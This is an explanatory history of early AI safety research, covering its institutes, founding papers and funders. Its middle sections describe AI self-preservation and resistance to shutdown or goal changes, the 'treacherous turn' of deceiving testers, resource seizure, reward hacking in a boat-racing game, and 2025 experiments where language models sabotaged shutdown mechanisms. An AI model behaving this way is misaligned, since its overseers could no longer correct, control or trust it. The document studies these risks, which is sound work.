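# Early AI safety research: its aims, first publications, standards and private funders, including Elon Musk

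## What was the early AI safety field, and what did it set out to do?

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It took shape as a field between about 2000 and 2018, when a few dozen people who were worried about advanced AI wrote papers, founded institutes and set up grant programmes. They worried most about machines that did not exist yet, so the early work was speculative and private donors paid for much of it.

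AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a system perfectly aligned with a criminal is still dangerous, so alignment alone does not make AI safe. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which includes futures in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them.

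Long before the field existed, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Bottles that nobody will buy pile up, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens without any malfunction or malice, because the owner wanted a profit but the factory was programmed to maximize production.

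### Why AI research left purpose out

AI researchers of the time knew that programs could go wrong, but they mostly left open what a program should be for. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the field had concentrated for some twenty years on agents, systems that perceive and act in an environment, and had judged them by their ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. "Good" here meant good relative to a goal that somebody else supplied. The paper describes the techniques as "neutral with respect to purpose". For example, a route planner finds the shortest path whether the vehicle is an ambulance or a getaway car.

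This division of labour made sense. The fourth edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) uses the term "standard model" for giving a machine a fully specified objective. Chess and finding the shortest path both come with an objective built in. If a researcher specifies the wrong objective in a laboratory, they can easily reset the system, correct the objective and try again.

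The remedy stops working once a system acts in the world, because the first run already has consequences. The objective also becomes much harder to write down. Russell and Norvig's example is a self-driving car. Any trip carries some risk of injury, so a car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage. The designer has to balance progress, risk, the passenger's comfort and the patience of other drivers, and nobody can settle all of those trade-offs in advance. A more capable machine makes the problem worse because it finds more ways to meet its objective as written without doing what the designer intended. A chess program able to reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power. Russell made this diagnosis as one of the field's leading advocates, but he and Norvig also concede that nearly all the technical material in their book still relies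 on the standard model.

By the end of 2016, the field had a real example as well as thought experiments. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the account, called the behaviour harmless in a video game, but they were troubled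 by designers' general habit of using a measure that is easy to compute because they cannot write down what they actually want.

### Forerunners

The basic worry was decades old by 2000. In a 1951 Manchester lecture quoted by Russell and Norvig, Alan Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Wiener added an argument about speed. A checkers program could already beat the man who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of play and training, and Wiener reasoned that people might not understand what such a machine was doing until long after it had finished, when criticism was no use. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines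 is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His reasoning also depends on each improvement not making the next one much harder to find, and nobody in 1965 had evidence either way. Burden describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on machine thought.

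### The organisations

What changed after 2000 was that people set up organisations to work on the question. The oldest is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded in the United States in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" was a name for the point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. The institute announced its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or MIRI, on 30 January 2013. (Burden gives 2012, the year in which it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.)

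The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including threats from advanced AI. The University of Cambridge followed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Timelines' online *Timeline of AI safety* lists the centre's launch under 2013. The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit based in the United States, in 2014. FLI did little research of its own and became important for bringing people together and making grants.

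Unlike the other organisations in the field, DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build the technology. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a company aiming at general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory backed by Sam Altman, an investor in start-ups, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Both employed people who worked on safety, so from the mid-2010s some of the field's researchers were paid by the organisations whose products they worried about.

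The period starts in 2000, when the Singularity Institute was founded. Its end date is more of a judgement. Timelines treats 2013 to 2022 as a single period of "mainstreaming", but its yearly entries show a change around 2018, when discussion and funding became a steadier routine of newsletters, forums and regular grant rounds. The field's scale and subject both shifted in 2019. The foundation Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to one new policy centre, more than five times the $10 million grant programme that Musk had financed in 2015. In the same year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating program, and at first withheld the full version, which started an argument about what laboratories should publish. Researchers were beginning to have general-purpose systems to work with. Some matters from the early years continued much longer, notably Musk's lawsuit over his donations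 to OpenAI, which a court decided in 2026.

### From building AI to making it safe

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, not to work on safety. They assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. If that were true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would look after human interests without being told to, and there would be no benefit in delaying it.

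Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in steps. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separated the goal of creating a mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world, and described a design for a benevolent one. "Friendly AI" remained the usual name for an advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for people; by MIRI's own account, the word "alignment" came more than a decade later. But the institute was still treating friendliness as one more feature to engineer on the way to a superhuman AI. In July 2001, a month after version 1.0 appeared, it formally began developing Flare, a programming language intended to help build one.

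Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) explains how he could hold both positions. He had noticed the problem but did not believe, at gut level, that failure was possible. In late 2002 he reread his 1997 AI proposals and worked out what they would have done, to the extent they were coherent. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build such a machine safely. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and MIRI dates its change of focus to around that year.

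On paper the change took far longer. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the statements of purpose from the institute's tax filings:

| Years | Stated purpose, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying general AI; foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI; improve humanity's chances of surviving future technologies |
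| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact; build one "as necessary" |

Even the last version keeps the option of building AI. In 2008 the institute helped pay for OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI whose leader, Ben Goertzel, was the institute's director of research until 2010. Burden finds it unclear exactly when the institute turned from creating AI to making it safe. Most likely, Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002 and 2003, and the organisation followed over the next decade.

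Some people who took the danger seriously disagreed with the new order of work. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would come second. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting there faster unless the plan led to a good outcome. Both points have force, and the disagreement was never really settled. MIRI went on to work on theory, while DeepMind and later OpenAI built systems and studied safety at the same time.

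### Three aims

Researchers across these organisations had three aims. First, they wanted to understand the problem: what a very capable system would do with a given goal, how such systems might arise and how bad the results could be. Philosophers and self-taught theorists did most of this work in the 2000s, using tools from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Second, they wanted technical methods for specifying goals, proving that a system has certain properties, and letting people correct or switch off a running machine. MIRI moved its main effort to mathematical research of this sort in 2013, and work on actual learning systems picked up in the years after. Third, they wanted developers to agree on norms for what they should and should not do. Competitors' conduct was part of the problem from the start, because a laboratory's caution would achieve little if a careless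 rival built a very capable system first.

The aims depend on one another. A norm that developers should build only controllable systems is of no practical use until somebody knows how to build one, and a technical method is hard to judge without knowing what it has to withstand.

Much early effort served none of the three directly. MIRI reports that from about 2006 to 2012 it focused mainly on creating communities and fields of inquiry concerned with existential risk and with clear thinking in general. The discussion site LessWrong came out of this work. Donors of the period did a lot of field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number of people, groups and publications in a field.

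Mainstream computer scientists arrived at related aims separately. The AAAI, the main American AI society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009, and Russell and colleagues presented their research priorities as a continuation of such efforts. Those priorities accompanied the open letter of 2015, which popularised the phrase "robust and beneficial" AI. "Beneficial" meant good for society, and "robust" meant that the benefits were guaranteed because the systems do what people want. The phrase covered self-driving cars as well as superintelligence, and a researcher could support the programme without holding any view about human extinction.

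### Principles, standards and binding rules

Norms for AI developers vary widely in strength, but people who write about AI often treat them as the same. A principle is a short statement of what developers ought to do, with no test of compliance and no penalty. A technical standard sets out requirements or procedures that an organisation can follow and others can check. Companies, experts and sometimes governments negotiate these standards in organisations called standards bodies. A binding rule is a requirement enforceable by law or contract.

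A company can sign an AI safety principle such as "Developers should keep their systems under human control" without changing what it does. A standard for switching a system off would specify how the shutdown mechanism must work, how often staff must test it and what records they must keep, so that an auditor could check whether the company complied. The company could ignore the auditor without consequences unless a statute or a contract with a customer made the standard compulsory, which is how voluntary standards usually acquire legal force.

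Russell and colleagues proposed judging any AI policy by criteria that included whether compliance can be verified, whether the policy can be enforced, whether it reduces risk, and whether it avoids stifling useful technology. A principle meets neither of the first two criteria, while a standard meets the first. A binding rule is supposed to meet both, but legal force alone does not make compliance verifiable. They used the proposed ban on autonomous weapons as an example, asking whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough and whether states could enforce the ban in practice.

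## What did the field's first publications argue?

Most of the field's early thinking is in eight works that appeared between 2001 and early 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote three alone, Nick Bostrom wrote another three, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote one, and four researchers from MIRI and Oxford wrote the last. The authors reasoned from assumptions about what a very capable machine with a goal would do, and none of the works reports an experiment. They concluded that such a machine could do enormous harm without malice or malfunction, by pursuing a slightly wrong goal very well, and that its competence would make it hard to correct.

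### Designing a friendly mind

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a nearly book-length design, Yudkowsky rejected the plan to build a machine first and restrain it afterwards. He argued that a machine able to rewrite its own code would sooner or later remove any rule that its goals gave it no reason to keep, so safeguards would last only if the machine would have chosen them itself.

One early argument used the example of an AI with three ultimate goals, one of which its programmers want to delete. If the AI allows the change, its later self will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three, so blocking the change serves those goals better. The AI can reach this conclusion without fearing change or wanting to rebel. Most of the later literature on controlling AI starts from some version of this argument.

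Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI unsure of its own goals. Under his "external reference semantics", the AI treats its written goals as guesses about something outside it, roughly what its programmers intended. If they delete a goal, the AI takes this as evidence that the guess was wrong and welcomes the correction. He knew that a careless version would fail. In one of his dialogues, an AI misreads a command to love its parents and decides to turn the universe into copies of them. The programmer patches it to care about his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied. Attaching probabilities to goals doesn't help if the AI's real target is whatever signal adjusts those probabilities.

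In the 2001 text, Yudkowsky was calm about the kind of disaster that later made the field famous. Sceptics had already imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" by the programmers, who would have to make the proof the machine's ultimate goal and leave out why anybody wanted it. Otherwise, a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would also notice that doing so defeats the purpose of the request. He expected researchers to see many small mistakes of this type in the laboratory before a large one. He also noticed that some subgoals, such as survival and control of matter, serve almost any ultimate goal, but judged that they were "not a killer problem". Within five years he had given up much of this confidence.

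His design also depended heavily on getting the beginning right. He reasoned that a young AI asked to assess another untested AI would recommend safeguards, so it should accept the same safeguards for itself. This argument works for an AI that already cares about being friendly and has no special attachment to itself, but Yudkowsky conceded that if the AI has stopped caring, the programmers have already failed.

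### What should a friendly machine aim at?

*Creating Friendly AI* left the content of friendliness mostly open. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starting with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", and extended the idea to humanity. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and that it should act only where those wishes agree.

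The essay's rules for agreement differ from voting. A weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. The essay also says that preventing something should require less agreement than steering humanity towards one specific future. If the wishes turn out too chaotic to predict, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

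The essay does not provide the procedure. Yudkowsky acknowledged this by joking that one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the waving of its leaves. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems, the great difficulty of implementing the proposal and the possibility that human values do not converge at all. Yudkowsky's rules at least address the second problem, since under them the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He warned readers that the topic was fun to argue about and ranked it below building a machine that keeps any chosen goal without wiping out humanity. He noted that a new insight had made the text outdated two days after he wrote it.

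### Paperclips

The field's best-known example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom deliberately chose a pointless goal. He saw no reason why a brilliant artificial mind should have the sensible, or at least recognisable, motives that people expect.

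Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not choose to change its top goal if it expected the change to make that goal less likely to be achieved. He considered this good news as well as bad, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. He limited the argument to minds with a definite top goal, which humans may not have, and recommended giving a superintelligence such a goal so that the argument would apply to it.

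He then concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if superintelligence came "with great care, as soon as possible," which may surprise readers of his later book. He reasoned that somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face the risk at some point. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could protect people from nanotechnological weapons, whereas in the other order they would have to survive both dangers in turn. He did not address in the paper what to do if care takes time, although much of the later debate about competition between laboratories is about that conflict.

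### The basic AI drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI could be dangerous even with an ordinary, harmless goal, unlike the strange goal of Bostrom's superintelligence. He presented the paper in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis, using a chess-playing robot as his example. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, goes through the argument step by step.

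The robot chooses whatever actions best serve its goal of winning at chess. It has a reason to improve its own software, which is unusually valuable because a faster algorithm helps in every later game. It also has a reason to write its goal down explicitly, because later versions will go on making changes, and those versions will serve the present goal only if that goal is clear.

The argument next uses an economic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. An agent that violates these conditions can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro's example is somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this traveller pays ten dollars for each move to a preferred city,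 after three moves they have spent thirty dollars and are back where they started. A machine inspecting its own code would find and remove such loops, and would end up close to the economists' rational agent.

The robot has three more drives. It protects its utility function, because a robot with a different function would not pursue chess. It protects itself, because it can't win games after somebody switches it off. It acquires space, energy and matter, because more of them help with almost any goal. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because a designer has to counteract them deliberately.

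He allowed for unusual cases in which a machine would not protect its goals. If storing the utility function takes up a lot of memory, a machine might delete parts that it never expects to use. It might also add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to an opponent to make its threats believable. The wording of the goal also matters. If the robot's goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins, it can raise the number directly without playing chess.

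Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, separated the claim that an AI could develop these drives from the claim that it very probably would. They found the first claim nearly certain, but the second depended on assumptions that Omohundro had not defended. People can be exploited in theory, for instance by sellers of extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick, so the pressure to become perfectly consistent is weak. An agent that is not yet a utility maximiser might also refuse to become one, for fear of losing values it had failed to write down. And many humans turn down power and self-improvement. A reader replied that someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, because rationality was only ever a means. That reply is correct, but it does not address the point that the pressure to become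 consistent is weak.

Omohundro had expected audiences to agree and start designing safer systems. Instead, some people stood up red in the face and shouted at him, as he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, objected more calmly that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which consider moves on a board and cannot represent a power switch. Omohundro, however, was talking about systems that model their own operation and their surroundings. The objection shows that his chess example was misleading, but it doesn't settle what would happen if somebody built the type of system he described.

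### A quarrel about smiling faces

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* came out in 2008, after drafts had circulated for two years. He announced it to a mailing list as the new standard introduction and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) criticized at length the habit of imagining machines as people. Pulp magazines used to show insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, which wrongly assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to the same things as the human illustrator. He found the same mistake in arguments that go straight from what an AI could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect it to without a reason to think it would want to. He made this criticism of both pessimists who said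 AI could kill us and optimists who said it could cure us, because neither group explained why an AI would choose to do so.

Yudkowsky's chapter divides failures into two kinds. A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, such as an AI that imposes its programmer's favourite political system. A technical failure means that the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and then base a more powerful machine's motives on that recognition. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

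In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected indignantly that Yudkowsky's scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He argued that even simple neural networks could learn that distinction, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from microscopic smileys, but questioned whether the concept it learned would exclude the smileys. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A vast number of these agree on any given set of training photographs, but some include the microscopic smileys and others exclude them. If the photographs contained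 no such smileys, how the machine classifies them depends on how it generalises from the labels, which may not match what the trainers had in mind.

He illustrated this with an old story, whose source he could not trace, about an army project that trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on test photographs but failed in use, because the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds. Likewise, an AI rewarded for smiles could behave well while it was too weak to get them except by pleasing people, then use other methods once it had the power. This contradicts what he had expected in 2001. If mistakes appear only when the system's circumstances change, researchers may not see small ones in the laboratory first.

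Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, reopened the dispute in 2015 with *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argued that a machine able to understand people would know that its makers never wanted tiny smileys, and that a system that made them anyway would be too incoherent to be superintelligent. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that knowing what somebody meant does not by itself supply a motive to do it. The defenders have the better logical case. But *Magical Categories* also describes the real problem of Friendly AI as communicating concepts such as "good" to a machine, and on that point Hibbard's optimism has held up better than Yudkowsky's pessimism. Language models now handle ordinary human concepts, including what counts as a real smile, without anyone having to define those concepts.

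The same chapter argued that the final jump in ability could be sudden. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear pile. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but if it leads to 1.0006, the process grows without limit. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with him in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected many firms to improve AI together by trading and copying one another's innovations, so that no single machine would outpace the whole economy. The pile analogy explains how a sudden jump is possible, but neither man had an estimate of the multiplier.

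### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

By 2012 these arguments were scattered across conference proceedings, websites and blog comments. Bostrom's article *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) reduced them to two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples, which resemble Omohundro's, are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

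Neither thesis implies a catastrophe. The full argument, which Bostrom completed in his 2014 book, needs further premises:

1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, staying in operation and gaining resources are useful.
3. Somebody will build an AI that pursues a final goal and can outmanoeuvre people.
4. That goal will probably leave out much of what people need or value.
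5. People control resources the AI could use, and they can interfere with it.

Therefore, unless its designers prevent it, such an AI will probably disempower people, even if nobody gave it a harmful purpose.

Some philosophers deny Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because they believe a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, and the founders of the Singularity Institute had once held a similar view. Bostrom replied that his thesis concerns intelligence in the narrow sense. If "reason" includes being moral, a machine could lack reason and still excel at planning, the ability that makes it dangerous. He allowed for some exceptions, since a simple program cannot hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that wants to be stupid will not remain intelligent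 for long.

A more useful reply is that the orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible, not how likely one is. Developers train systems on human writing and human feedback and discard the ones they dislike, rather than choosing goals at random, so humane goals could be much more common than the thesis alone suggests. This process could also produce systems that only look humane. Which result is more likely depends on the training methods, and philosophical argument alone cannot settle it.

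Advocates of instrumental convergence have themselves pointed out exceptions to it. In 2001 Yudkowsky observed that an agent whose goal can be fully completed has no reason to keep existing afterwards. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the exception of an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Even for an open-ended goal, something useful may not be worth what it takes to get it. A company would find it useful to own its suppliers' factories, but it usually just buys the parts. An AI would choose seizure over trade only if seizure took little effort or risk, which would require the AI to be much stronger than everyone else. The second premise therefore depends on the third more than its usual presentation suggests.

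The third premise drew the best-known objection of these years. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why a powerful AI should act on goals at all. He argued that a superhuman "tool" could handle any question the way Google Maps plans a route, by working out the best answer, displaying it and waiting. Yudkowsky replied that a system searching for the best plan still needs a criterion of "best", and that people cannot check a plan whose consequences they do not understand. He also expected users to want systems that act for them. This last point has proved the most accurate, since companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But Karnofsky was right that useful and very capable systems could come first as tools that answer questions.

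Critics made the same case as Hibbard against the claim that the AI's goal would leave out what matters. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suggested in a 2015 review of Bostrom's book that designers could name some admirable people who are now dead and tell the AI to do nothing those people would have seriously disapproved of. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that an AI might understand this instruction without being motivated to follow it. By then, both sides agreed that a capable machine could learn human values as facts about humans, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make the machine act on them.

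### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first work to put the whole case in one place. He treated the speed of an intelligence explosion as the design effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is to make. If an AI contributes more and more of the design effort and recalcitrance does not rise as fast, progress accelerates. I. J. Good's 1965 argument had left out recalcitrance, though Bostrom could not measure it either. A project that got far enough ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

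Bostrom argued that even thorough testing before release could reveal little about an AI's goals, because of a possibility he called the "treacherous turn". An AI with bad goals, if it understands its situation, has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off, and it drops the pretence only once they cannot. The argument is sound as a warning about relying on behaviour in tests. If it is right, a dangerous AI would behave like a safe one during testing, so researchers need other evidence, such as inspection of the system's internal workings, to tell them apart.

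Much of Bostrom's book examines ways to control a superintelligence. Some limit what it can do, for example by isolating it from the outside world or shutting it down automatically when it shows signs of danger. Others shape what it wants, by writing down rules, giving it modest ambitions, or having it work out what people would want on reflection, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. Bostrom found weaknesses in all of them. He was especially worried about "perverse instantiation", where the AI meets the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate, such as paralysing people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing later used the claim that most final goals allow this as a starting point for the design problem.

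### A button that nobody maintains

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, deals mathematically with one small part of the control problem. It calls an AI corrigible if the AI cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an AI should let them change it or switch it off, not deceive them, repair its safety mechanisms or report that they are broken, and build the same properties into any system it creates.

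Suppose an AI's utility function gives it a score of 10 if it keeps running and 1 if its operators press a shutdown button, and there is an even chance they will press it. The AI's expected score is 5.5. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it gets 9 for certain, so it has a reason to do so. Raising the score for shutdown to 15 would only reverse the problem, because the AI would then have a reason to press the button itself or frighten somebody into pressing it.

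Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had proposed a method called utility indifference in 2010. It pays the AI a bonus after shutdown that exactly covers the loss:

bonus = 10 − 1 = 9

The AI now expects a value of 10 whether or not the operators press the button. This indifference removes its reason to resist the operators but gives it no reason to help them. Disabling the button would reduce that value to 9, so the AI leaves it alone. But if the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the value to 9.9, the AI does not repair it. If the AI writes a successor program, it leaves out a shutdown button, because adding one takes effort and gains it nothing. If a plan worth 10.2 would also cut the button's wires, the AI chooses that plan.

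The bonus can also give the AI a reason to get itself shut down. The designers set it to what the AI expects without shutdown minus what it expects with shutdown, so the AI's overall expectation always equals its expectation when nobody presses the button. Suppose the 10 is an average of two equally likely results, 12 and 8. If the AI can get the operators to press the button whenever the result would have been 8, it is shut down half the time, but only the 12s remain among the cases without a press, so its overall expectation rises to 12.

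Soares and his co-authors concluded that no proposal they knew of had all the properties they wanted, and described even this simple problem as wide open. Fourteen years after Yudkowsky raised the difficulty, the field could state it precisely but had no solution. However, the paper assumes an agent that maximises a fixed utility function, and it is unclear how closely any trained system fits that description.

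### Where the works appeared

| Year | Work | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Self-published by the Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Edited volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | Self-published by the Singularity Institute |
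| 2008 | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Proceedings of the first AGI conference |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, Oxford University Press |
| 2012 | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | The journal *Minds and Machines* |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Trade book, Oxford University Press |
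| 2015 | Soares and others, *Corrigibility* | Workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference |

Only *The Superintelligent Will* went through peer review at an academic journal. Yudkowsky instead circulated *Creating Friendly AI* on a mailing list for comment before its launch, and the quarrel with Hibbard took place on personal web pages and blogs. These discussions were fast and open to anyone, but most participants were already interested in the subject. Machine learning professors could ignore them without harming their careers, and most did.

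The authors also relied on one another. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions preliminary experimental evidence that an AI confined to a text interface might persuade someone to let it out, citing a web page by Yudkowsky about a role-playing exercise in which he played the AI. In the 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. The authors were isolated partly by choice and partly because they had so few colleagues, so errors could go uncorrected for longer than they would have in a larger field.

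*Superintelligence* mostly brought existing arguments to a wider audience. An Oxford philosopher wrote it, a well-known university press published it, and it sold well enough to reach the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. Many AI researchers remained unconvinced, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that November that malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for hundreds of years. But they now had one book to argue against, and some published their objections.

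### How the arguments look now

The philosopher Christian Tarsney restated instrumental convergence in terms of decision theory in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the thesis but doubted that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This claim is narrower than Omohundro's, and it supports the suspicion that the argument depends heavily on how strong the AI is compared with everyone else.

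Researchers can now also run experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade gave language models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, some even when instructed to allow shutdown, and in one condition the rate of sabotage reached 97 percent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in 2025 and found that the models they studied stopped resisting once they were told plainly in the prompt that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

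Omohundro's reasoning could explain the sabotage, since a model that is off cannot complete its work. Confusion about two conflicting instructions could also explain it, and a clearer request would not have made a chess robot with a fixed utility function obedient.

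## Who paid for the field before 2015?

Before 2015, AI safety research was funded mostly by gifts from a few people who had made money in technology, and the sums were small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at about $1 million each. It had no figures for the other groups it listed because they were too new. MIRI depended on donors who already accepted its arguments. FHI also had to satisfy a university, which affected what it studied and published.

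### The Singularity Institute's first backers

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after it gained tax-exempt status. A prospective donor later reviewed its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results on LessWrong as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). In the early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. It said it used no public funds for these grants because he was also an officer. The money therefore probably came from insiders, most likely his co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins. At the end of 2004 the institute held about $32,000.

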